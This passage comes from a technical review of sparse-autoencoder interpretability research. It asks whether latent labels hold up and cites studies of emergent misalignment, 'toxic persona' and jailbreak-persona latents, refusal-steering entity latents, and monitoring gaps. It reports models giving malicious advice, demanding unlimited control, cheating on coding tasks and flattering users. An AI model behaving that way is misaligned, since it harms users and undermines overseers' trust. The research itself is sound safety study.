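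However, the model failed 70.1% of the problems. A rule that flagged every answer would have a precision of 70.1%, a sensitivity of 100% and an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the latent's. If the test problems had the same failure rate, the latent must have flagged about 98% of the correct answers too. After further training to follow instructions, the model failed 61.6% of the problems, and the latent's F1 fell to 0.772. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.762. The latent carries some information, but far too little to detect errors reliably. Its AUROC is about 0.6, meaning that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one about 60% of the time (50% would be chance).

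Balanced test sets can also make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on many latents at once to separate faulty Java functions from their corrected versions. The best reached an F1 of 0.89 on a collection of 90 recent bugs, a fifth of which were held out for testing. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 89%, it flagged 11% of the correct functions. In a project where one function in 100 is faulty, only about 8% of its alarms would then be right. On a second collection, with artificially inserted bugs, the best F1 was 0.67, the same as flagging every function would score.

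Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by using artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from known concepts and scores each latent as a detector for the concept it matches best. But it counts any activation above zero as firing, so its scores correspond to the "any activation" rows of the table and would understate the performance of a latent that works well only above a higher threshold.

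### The addition latent and a sharper hypothesis

Templeton and colleagues could test the label "functions that add numbers" more strictly than "errors in code" because it is narrower. Latent 1M/697189 fires on the name `bar` when the program defines `bar` as a function that adds its inputs, but not when `bar` multiplies them. It also fires at the end of the definition of any function that performs addition. A latent that detects nearby plus signs could produce both patterns.

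The team therefore tested functions that call other functions. Two programs each define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies. In one, `bar` calls `foo`, and in the other, `bar` calls `goo`. The latent fires for `bar` only in the program where `bar` calls `foo`. Neither version of `bar` contains a plus sign, both programs have the same plus sign in `foo`, and the function names don't indicate arithmetic. To distinguish the two cases, the model has to connect `bar` to `foo` and `foo` to addition.

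The clamping test was equally specific. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Normally, the model explained the code step by step and answered 2. With the latent clamped to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. An invented error message could fit several labels, such as failure, tracebacks or broken code, but this answer and explanation fit few labels other than addition.

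Unlike the code-error latent, the addition latent also has some evidence of an effect on the output at its natural strength. When the model had to execute a block of code with an addition function, this latent was among the ten with the strongest attributions, which estimate how much the output would change if each latent were switched off.

The label is exact enough to check automatically on thousands of programs. A script could generate random chains of functions, run them, and record which ones return the sum of their inputs. Comparing those results with the latent's activations would measure both specificity and sensitivity without a language model as judge. The test could also include cases where the possible labels disagree, such as a function named `add` that multiplies, one that joins two strings with `+`, or one that adds by subtracting a negative number. Templeton and colleagues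 published only a few hand-written programs, so it is still unknown how often the latent gets such cases right.

Running the code would only partly show whether it contains an error. It would catch a division by zero, but it would also flag a script that runs `exit 1` on purpose. Finding the error in the program that adds up the wrong positions in a list also requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

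## Can one latent explain a particular behaviour of a model?

The Arabic, bridge and code-error studies started with a latent and examined what it responds to. Researchers can also start with a model's behaviour and search the dictionary for a latent that produces it. This makes the evidence harder to weigh, because if they chose a latent for its correlation with the behaviour, they can't also use that correlation to test it.

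### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o with thousands of wrong answers on topics such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

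To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training. They then narrowed down the latents in stages, using 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers.

| Latents left | How the team chose them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Largest average rise in activation on the 44 questions after fine-tuning on bad data |
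| 40 | Most misaligned answers when steering GPT-4o with each latent at one fixed strength |
| 10 | Most misaligned answers at the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent |

Steering here means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token. Unlike clamping, it doesn't hold the latent's activation at one value. The strength was first fixed at 0.4 times the typical size of the layer's activations, and the team later tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75.

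The strongest of the final ten latents was #10, numbered for having the tenth-largest rise in activation. None of the nine latents with larger rises reached the final ten, so the size of the rise poorly predicted which latents affected the behaviour.

Latent #10, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, responds most strongly on web text to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as two wartime airmen joking about shelling mansions. In real chats, it responds to offensive passages and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules. Its direction is closest to tokens such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions". When the team steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a cartoon villain and asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered one wish. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed their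 misalignment.

Calling this a "persona" latent implies that it responds to a character and not just to harmful requests. To test this, the team collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a language model mark the prompts that told the assistant to adopt a transgressive character. The latent's peak activation separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second comparison is more informative because both groups are attempts to get harmful output. These prompts were not used to choose the latent.

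Another experiment suggests why training on bad advice would activate this latent. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured how well the model predicted each training set. Prediction improved on all the incorrect-advice datasets and worsened on almost all the correct ones. So adopting the toxic persona helps the model predict bad advice, and fine-tuning can reduce the loss by strengthening the persona. The persona also includes other behaviours, which would explain why the bad behaviour extends beyond car maintenance.

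### How much of the misalignment the latent explains

Latent #10 is enough to produce misalignment in GPT-4o, but it doesn't account for everything the fine-tuned models do. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors. Steering with #31, a latent for sarcasm and satire, increased factual errors. The team also compared the kinds of misconduct in each fine-tuned model with those each latent produces, and no fine-tuned model matched any single latent.

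The latent's activity also doesn't perfectly match misaligned behaviour. The latent was active in every emergently misaligned model the team examined, but its activity also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and scored 0% on the 44-question test. The cheating model was more deceptive in other tests, so the rise could be a correct warning, but it could equally be a false alarm for the behaviour the latent is supposed to explain. Conversely, models fine-tuned on human-written text gave some malicious answers and became partly incoherent while the latent stayed nearly inactive. The team thinks this is a different phenomenon.

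The team had looked only at latents whose activation rose, but OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined those whose activation fell. The latent that fell most, #-1, is most active on the token that opens each assistant reply, and the web text that activates it most is instructional and explanatory. Steering the misaligned models towards it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when steered down in the original model. If suppressing a toxic persona latent or restoring a helpful one can each stop the misbehaviour, neither latent alone explains it.

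### Known and unknown entities

When asked about people or works they have no information on, language models sometimes invent facts and sometimes decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for latents that influence which of these happens in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion (2B) and 9 billion (9B) parameters. The researchers took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong because a model can guess.

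They then scored every latent in every layer on the last token of the entity's name:

```
separation score = share of known entities on which the latent is active
                 − share of unknown entities on which it is active
```

A latent active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for players. The team ranked latents by their worst score across the four types, so a latent that scored 0.75 on players but 0.2 on songs would count as 0.2. For latents that respond to unknown entities, they subtracted the known rate from the unknown rate instead. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens. In the 2B model, the top-ranked known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top-ranked unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

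Both latents came from dictionaries for the base models, but the team tested their effects on the chat versions, which Google had trained to refuse some questions. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering the 2B chat model with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to almost 100%. The same intervention made it refuse a question about a famous player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when steered with this latent.

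These pushes were about twice the normal size of the layer's activations. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an answer without these phrases could be an invented fact or just a muddled reply. The published count is therefore a better measure of refusals than of invented facts.

The team removed the unknown-entity direction by altering every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along it, and refusals in the 2B model fell sharply. Unlike steering, this provides evidence that the model's ordinary refusals depend on the direction. A second model altered to remove a random direction would make the result firmer, because changing every matrix could disturb refusals for other reasons.

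### Controls for the entity latents

The team traced part of the mechanism to attention heads that normally copy facts from the entity's name to the place where the answer begins. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced the attention these heads paid to the name, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. As an unusually thorough control, the team compared these changes with the effects of ten random latents at the same layer and strength. In the 2B model, the known-entity latent had a larger effect than all ten random latents, and the unknown-entity latent had a larger effect than nine. In the 9B model, the unknown-entity latent had a larger effect than only one, although the runner-up from the search exceeded nine.

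They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These should be unknown, apart from titles that overlap with older text.

| Share of the new songs on which the latent is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The direction is right in all three models, but the unknown-entity latent in the 2B model missed nearly half the songs. Someone using it to predict invented answers would miss many of them.

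Another possibility is that the latents only track how predictable the last token was. "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael", and the end of an obscure name is not. The team calculated the correlation between each latent's activation and the probability of the current token over a large text collection, and dismissed the results, at most 0.067, as negligible. But a latent that is active on very few tokens can't correlate strongly with anything that varies over all of them. If a latent is simply on or off, then

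```
correlation ≈ √(share of tokens where active) × (difference in average predictability,

in standard deviations)
```

The known-entity latent in the 2B model is active on 0.6% of tokens. At that frequency, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens on which it fires are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average (0.067/√0.006 ≈ 0.9), which is a large difference. A latent for famous names should fire on predictable tokens anyway, so this doesn't refute the label, but the test can't rule out that the latent tracks predictability instead. The unknown-entity latent in the same model has a correlation of zero, which does count against this alternative. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable last tokens would settle the question for both latents.

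The search also worked in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the unknown-entity latent again raised refusals but the known-entity latent did not lower them. The evidence that the known-entity latent prevents refusals is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the unknown-entity latent causes them.

### A jailbreak persona in Gemma 3

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for persona latents in four open models. They improved the comparison by fine-tuning each model twice, on good and on bad advice from the same field, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A latent that rose only because the training text was about medicine would rise in both fine-tuned models and cancel out. From the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, they selected about 30 per model by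 reading the automatically written labels.

The most notable latent was #16410 in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Adding its direction to a model fine-tuned on good advice produced misaligned answers 62.08% of the time, compared with at most 35% for Gemma 3 fine-tuned on bad advice. The steered model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, sometimes noting that they were hypothetical.

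The test used eight questions with 30 answers each, so the figure corresponds to 149 of 240 answers. This was the best result over many latents and strengths, so it is likely to be too high. But luck can't explain the effect, because the sampling error is about 3 percentage points and the versions of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on good advice gave no misaligned answers without steering. The small number of questions is a more serious limit, since more answers to the same eight questions can't show how the model would respond to others.

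Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool of strongly shifted latents. The average best misalignment rate was 0.06% for Gemma 2, 0.06% for Llama and 0.20% for Qwen, against 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the latents chosen by label. Choosing by label therefore helped, but only about 20% of the chosen candidates caused misalignment, and a latent's rank by shift didn't predict its effect. The published averages leave out Gemma 3, the model with the headline result.

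They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the latents that caused misalignment. The top documents contained many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. So the text that activates a latent most strongly can be a poor guide to the training data that would bring out the behaviour.

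### The five claims applied to behaviour-first latents

The table sets the three cases against the protocol that Bricken and colleagues used for the Arabic latent.

| Claim | Toxic persona, GPT-4o | Entity latents, Gemma 2 | Jailbreak persona, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Persona jailbreaks against other prompts; no rate on ordinary text | Activity on the opposite kind of entity and on random tokens | Label only |
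| Sensitivity | Same jailbreak test | Share of entities detected, including new songs | Not measured |
| Downstream effects | Logit weights, steering both ways, loss on training data | Steering, removal of the direction, attention | Steering |
| No matching neuron | No search | No search | No search |
| Counterpart in another model | No direct search | Same search in two more models | Similar labels in three more models |

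The behaviour-first studies focus mostly on downstream effects, the weak point of the bridge study, and provide less evidence about what else activates the latent. For instance, nobody knows what share of the toxic persona latent's activations on ordinary web text involve a toxic character.

None of the three studies reports ablating one of these latents alone at its natural activation. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that chat models adopt, gives a reason for skipping this test. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour tied to it, probably because other latents carried the same information. A null result would be hard to interpret, though a positive one would still be valuable. Steering avoids this redundancy problem but has other limits.

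### Selection effects

Suppose a dictionary of 2.1 million latents contains nothing relevant to a behaviour, and each latent fires at random on half of all prompts. A researcher compares ten prompts on which the model shows the behaviour with ten on which it doesn't. The chance that a given latent fires on all of the first ten and none of the second ten is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. On average, about two latents will therefore separate the prompts perfectly by luck. Each of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of also separating 20 new prompts.

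This is why Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents on half of the entities and kept 40% for testing. They used the same split to find a latent in a Gemma chat model that helps predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right. Its AUROC on test data was 0.73, which is modest but not inflated by this kind of luck. Wang and colleagues' latent #10 perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but they found it through a ranking that used nine of the misaligned models. A fairer score would use only models left out of the ranking.

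More data of the same kind can rule out chance but not confounding. If the model writes "wait" whenever it reasons at length, a latent for the word "wait" will separate reasoning from other text on any number of new examples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises this concern about latents that researchers select by comparing reasoning with other text. In a small experiment, steering with three such latents in a Gemma 3 model never improved accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three latents. The paper doesn't treat steering as a reliable test of whether a latent encodes reasoning.

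A latent that correlates with a concept may also have no effect on the output. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) asks AI agents to find latents for given concepts. For Portuguese, agents built on three models found latent 41424, and steering with it made the model under study write fluent Portuguese. Agents built on four other models submitted latents that correlated with Portuguese text but had no effect on the responses to any of the six test instructions.

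Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore changed how they choose candidates. They estimated how much each latent contributed to a particular answer by multiplying two numbers:

```
attribution = − (slope of the loss along the latent's direction)
              × (activation along that direction − its usual average)
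```

The loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. If a latent is 50 units above its average but the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero, its attribution is zero. A latent 10 units above its average with a slope of −0.02 has an attribution of 0.2, because returning it to its average would raise the loss by about 0.2. Ranking by activation would put the irrelevant latent first.

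The team applied this to 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. The top 100 contained more latents that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation. The same latent ranked first in both this case study and a second one, on a model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. It also had the strongest steering effect in both, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its top examples are heated political arguments, and the team calls it "provocative". Because this latent can produce two such different faults, it is a weak explanation of either one in particular.

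A fair test also needs a comparison with latents that weren't selected for the behaviour. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) used paired answers to find a latent for sycophancy (flattering agreement) in Qwen models, and added its direction during further training. Sycophancy fell and refusals of harmful requests sometimes rose, but random directions increased refusals as much or more. Without that control, the rise in refusals would have seemed to come from the sycophancy latent.

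Even a well-controlled comparison can understate the uncertainty if it leaves out the search that chose the latent. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), which tested latents that predict wrong multiple-choice answers, acknowledges that its confidence intervals treat the shortlist as fixed, though a different sample of questions might have produced a different one. One remedy is to shuffle the labels that mark which answers show the behaviour and repeat the whole search, including the steering. If the best latent found with shuffled labels steers nearly as well as the original, the search has found little. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses similar permutation controls when ranking latents, before any steering.

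Researchers can also try several tests and report only those that worked. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) addresses this by estimating its main quantities on held-out data and stating which analyses were planned in advance and which were added after the overall results were seen.

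## Does a latent that passes these checks mean what its label says?

A latent can pass every check on how researchers chose it and still have a misleading label. Measuring specificity can't catch a label that is too broad, as with renaming the bridge latent. If a latent fires on 50 tokens in a sample, all of them about spaniels, then "spaniels", "dogs" and "animals" all have perfect specificity as labels, even if the sample contains 60 tokens about spaniels, 500 about dogs and 5,000 about animals.

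| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniels | 100% | 83% |
| Dogs | 100% | 10% |
| Animals | 100% | 1% |

All three labels have perfect specificity, and only sensitivity shows that the first is the best.

### Sensitivity on newly written text

Measuring sensitivity requires text about the concept, and Templeton and colleagues knew of no unbiased way to get it for the bridge latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided part of the problem by leaving the label out. They measured how often a latent fires on new text that resembles the text already known to activate it:

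1. Run 2 million tokens through the model and collect 15 snippets that activate the latent: the ten strongest, and five more drawn with a preference for strong activations. Each snippet includes the ten tokens on either side of the one that activated the latent.
2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model and count the share that activate the latent.

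If the prompt includes a label, a low score could mean either that the latent is unreliable or that the label is wrong. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The team thinks this is because such labels are sometimes too general.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 in automated interpretation, 82 fired on at most half of their ten new texts, including 23 that fired on at most two. Ten texts is a small sample, but luck can't explain most of these failures. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 90%, we would expect only about two to fire on five or fewer of ten independent texts.

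GPT-4.1-mini might have written bad texts, so the team ran a blind check. Human annotators took 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent and compared them with real examples for that latent. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the real examples and only one text unrelated. When the texts were themselves real examples, they rated 83% indistinguishable. So the latents did fail to activate on text that should have activated them.

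One can excuse a latent's weak firing on unrelated text by arguing that strong activations matter most. That argument doesn't apply when the latent fails to fire on text that fits its label, because a latent that stays at zero has no effect.

The failure rate of 6% (82 of 1,347) probably understates the problem. The new texts mostly imitate the strongest examples, which are the easy cases. Any activation above zero counted as a success, so a detector with a threshold at half the maximum activation, as a critic of the code-error latent suggested, would miss more. The team also excluded latents that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens or often failed to activate on their own shortened snippets, which left 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents. A latent that fires on one token in a million would have about two examples, so the test leaves out the rare concepts that an auditor might care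 about most.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in all seven kinds of autoencoder they compared. The decline suggests that latents in larger dictionaries more often fail to fire on texts about their narrow topics. Splitting broad latents cleanly into narrower ones wouldn't cause this, because a latent that responds only to spaniels is tested on new texts about spaniels and should fire on them.

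### Why a latent for words beginning with S misses "short"

Absorption is one cause of such gaps, and *A is for Absorption* examines a case in detail. The paper studies first letters because anyone can check whether a word begins with S. For each letter, it trains a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the model's activations, and compares the probe with the latent that best matches it.

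Latent 6510, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, responds to words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", including "SHORT", fires instead.

The team used three tests to find out whether latent 1085 also supplies the information that "short" begins with S. First, they compared its direction with the probe's. The cosine similarity is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

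Second, they gave the model solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of "short". Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. Third, they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, and the large effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the latent's small "starts with S" component, not on the rest of what the latent represents about the word.

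The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. The autoencoder can represent the word exactly in two ways:

```
two latents, each at 1:               penalty = λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ
one latent along the combined
direction, at √2:                     penalty = λ × √2 ≈ 1.41λ
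```

The second way reduces the penalty by about 30%, but only if the general S latent does not activate on "short". Training therefore favours an encoder that recognises words beginning with S except "short". The team found the same effect in an artificial setting with four concepts and four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general concept stopped activating whenever the specific one was present.

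The team found absorption in every dictionary they tested, at higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the general latents don't activate at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already copied the letter information to a later token.

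In a case like "short", the dictionary as a whole loses nothing because another latent covers the word. But a detector for words beginning with S that used latent 6510 alone would miss "short", and ablating the latent would leave the model able to spell the word. A specificity test can't reveal this gap because it includes only tokens on which the latent fires. Checking the latent against a list of words would reveal it, but nobody has a complete list of cases for a concept such as deception.

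The Arabic-script latent may have the same kind of gap. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent does. But Bricken and colleagues didn't test whether that second latent also carries the general "Arabic" direction, so the two latents could simply be covering different Arabic tokens.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

A label such as "political leaders" implies that the latent responds to political leaders in any language the model can read. The Serbian comparison mentioned for the bridge latent covered whole sets of latents, but *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested individual labels. It used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with two Serbian versions that differ only in their alphabet.

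Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and kept only latents that fired on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version. Karne then used a language model to remove latents whose Neuronpedia labels described surface form or language instead of content. The table shows how often the remaining latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
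|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, latents missed Serbian Cyrillic more than four times as often as reworded English. That comparison favours English, because the test included only latents that fired on the English sentence, and Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias, since neither script was used to select latents. In the same layer, the miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin, with a confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48.

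For example, a layer 53 latent labeled "political leaders" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about Hu advising developing countries, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Labels from two language models gave almost the same results, which suggests that the problem is the latents' coverage and not one model's choice of words. Karne also checked a sample of the failing latents by hand and found that most of the labels accurately described the top examples but did not indicate where the latent would stop responding.

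Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms of text that the model saw most often in training. English makes up roughly 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian under 0.3%. The miss rates rise as these shares fall, but the experiment didn't vary the training data, so this explanation is untested.

The test is also limited because it records which latents are active only on the last token of each sentence. A latent that fired on an athlete's name but stopped before the end would count as a miss, so some misses may reflect how long a latent stays active. Karne also points out that a more general latent may fire in place of the missing one, as in absorption, but leaves that question open. Either way, someone monitoring a single latent labeled "violent content" could miss violent text in a language that is rare in the model's training data.

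### A prophage latent and an outside standard

For most text concepts, only a person or another language model can judge a label. Genomes offer something closer to an independent standard, because biologists have already annotated many of their parts. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one layer of Evo 2, a language model that reads DNA one base at a time. They then searched for latents that were more active in regions with a particular annotation.

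One of these, f/19746, is active in *prophages*, stretches of DNA that a virus has inserted into a bacterium's genome. In the *E. coli* genome, it fires on prophages that annotators had already marked, including a degraded one. The label "prophage DNA" therefore passes a test against annotations made without Evo 2.

Further tests complicated the label "prophage DNA". Bacteria store short pieces of DNA from past invaders, called spacers, between repeated sequences in regions called CRISPR arrays. The latent fires on these spacers, as expected, since many come from viruses. But it also fires on artificial spacers whose letters have been scrambled, so it can't be recognising viral sequences there. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates the position of a spacer with viral DNA. If so, "DNA that probably came from a virus, judging by its surroundings" would be a better label. However,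 a latent that responds to any unfamiliar sequence between repeats would also fire on scrambled spacers. Testing the latent on scrambled DNA between repeats from outside a CRISPR array could help to distinguish these explanations.

The latent also fires on regions that geNomad, a program for finding viral DNA, didn't mark as viral. Some of these regions contain genes typical of prophages, such as those for enzymes that insert DNA into a genome. As with the strict DNA proxy for the one-layer model, either the reference or the latent may be wrong.

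In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of the latent on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The latent fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired mainly elsewhere. After they smoothed and grouped its activations, its average Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.636. By the approximation used for the Arabic latent, this corresponds to a specificity and sensitivity of about 64% each, if the two are equal. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad scored about 0.79.

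A latent that nobody trained to find prophages did nearly as well as a classifier trained to find them. But a researcher who looked only at the clean example in *E. coli* would have overestimated how well the latent finds prophages across bacteria.

The reference annotations had gaps too. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that the annotations left out but at least two of the models they compared had flagged as viral. They judged 22 of these to be likely prophages and 92 possible ones. Most of the rest showed only a weak viral signal or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which share many features with prophages. The published scores are therefore slightly too low, but correcting the annotations would probably not remove most of the false alarms.

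Such standards also let researchers check many concepts at once. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, compared Evo 2's latents with human genome annotations in 55 evaluations. In 42 of them, the latents matched the annotations better than the model's raw activations did, and the F1 exceeded 0.7 in 26 of those.

### Whether a second dictionary finds the same latent

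A label can describe a latent accurately even if the latent is specific to one training run. All four latents that Bricken and colleagues checked had close counterparts in a second one-layer model, but a larger study suggests that result is unusual. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

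They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to make the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

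The results for the one-layer model probably look better for three reasons. Its dictionary was small, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger ones. It also used ReLU and an L1 penalty, which gave more stable results than the newer TopK method, which lets only a fixed number of latents be active at once. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Finally, the four latents were hand-picked for easily recognisable contexts.

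The two studies also used different tests. Bricken and colleagues compared activations because directions in two separately trained models aren't directly comparable, while Paulo and Belrose compared the weights of dictionaries trained on the same model.

A latent without a partner can still be meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well a label predicts its latent's activity. The nearest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. So a researcher who trained the second dictionary would either have no latent for this concept or find it spread over several. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

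Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models and dictionary sizes, they found that stable latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while unstable latents have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. This is similar to the argument that strong activations matter most, but applied to whole latents. Their synthetic experiments also suggest that groups of unstable latents can cover the same small region of activation space in every run, even if the individual latents differ.

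For example, suppose activations for a group of related concepts spread evenly over a plane. One dictionary covers the plane with three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct every point in the plane, and both have the same average loss. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the six latents would count as shared, even though both dictionaries recover the same plane.

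A counterpart in a second dictionary is good evidence that the latent's direction isn't arbitrary, but the lack of one doesn't show that the label is wrong. The defence is also weaker for auditors than for people who want to reconstruct activations, because a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour could have little effect on average and still matter a great deal when it fires.

Changing the size of a dictionary raises the same problem. Templeton and colleagues listed 22 latents in their 1M dictionary as relevant to safety, and the critic of the code-error latent on LessWrong found that only 7 of them had a related entry in the list for the 34M dictionary. The critic took this as evidence that dictionaries don't consistently find the same important latents.

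Another reader objected that the published lists were never meant to be complete, and was 80% confident of finding counterparts for at least some of the missing latents in the full 34M dictionary. The critic accepted that the lists might be incomplete. The tally therefore compares only the published examples from each dictionary. Even a full comparison would be complicated by latent splitting, because the narrower latents could have different labels. Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so anyone with access to their weights could compare the directions and count how many of the 22 latents have a close match.

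## Does clamping a latent show that the model uses it?

A label usually implies something about what a latent does as well as what activates it. In large models, most of the evidence about what a latent does comes from clamping or steering. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent makes Claude 3 Sonnet call itself a bridge, but this alone doesn't show that Sonnet uses the latent whenever it deals with the bridge. That conclusion combines three claims, and the usual tests provide more evidence about some of them than others.

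| Claim | Logit weights | Ablation on ordinary text | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent's direction can change the output | Yes in a one-layer model, partly in a deep one | Yes, if predictions change | Yes |
| The model relies on the latent at its normal activation | Only a hint | Yes, if predictions get worse | No |
| The change matches the label | Yes, if few layers follow | Yes, if the affected predictions fit the label | Yes, at the clamped strength |

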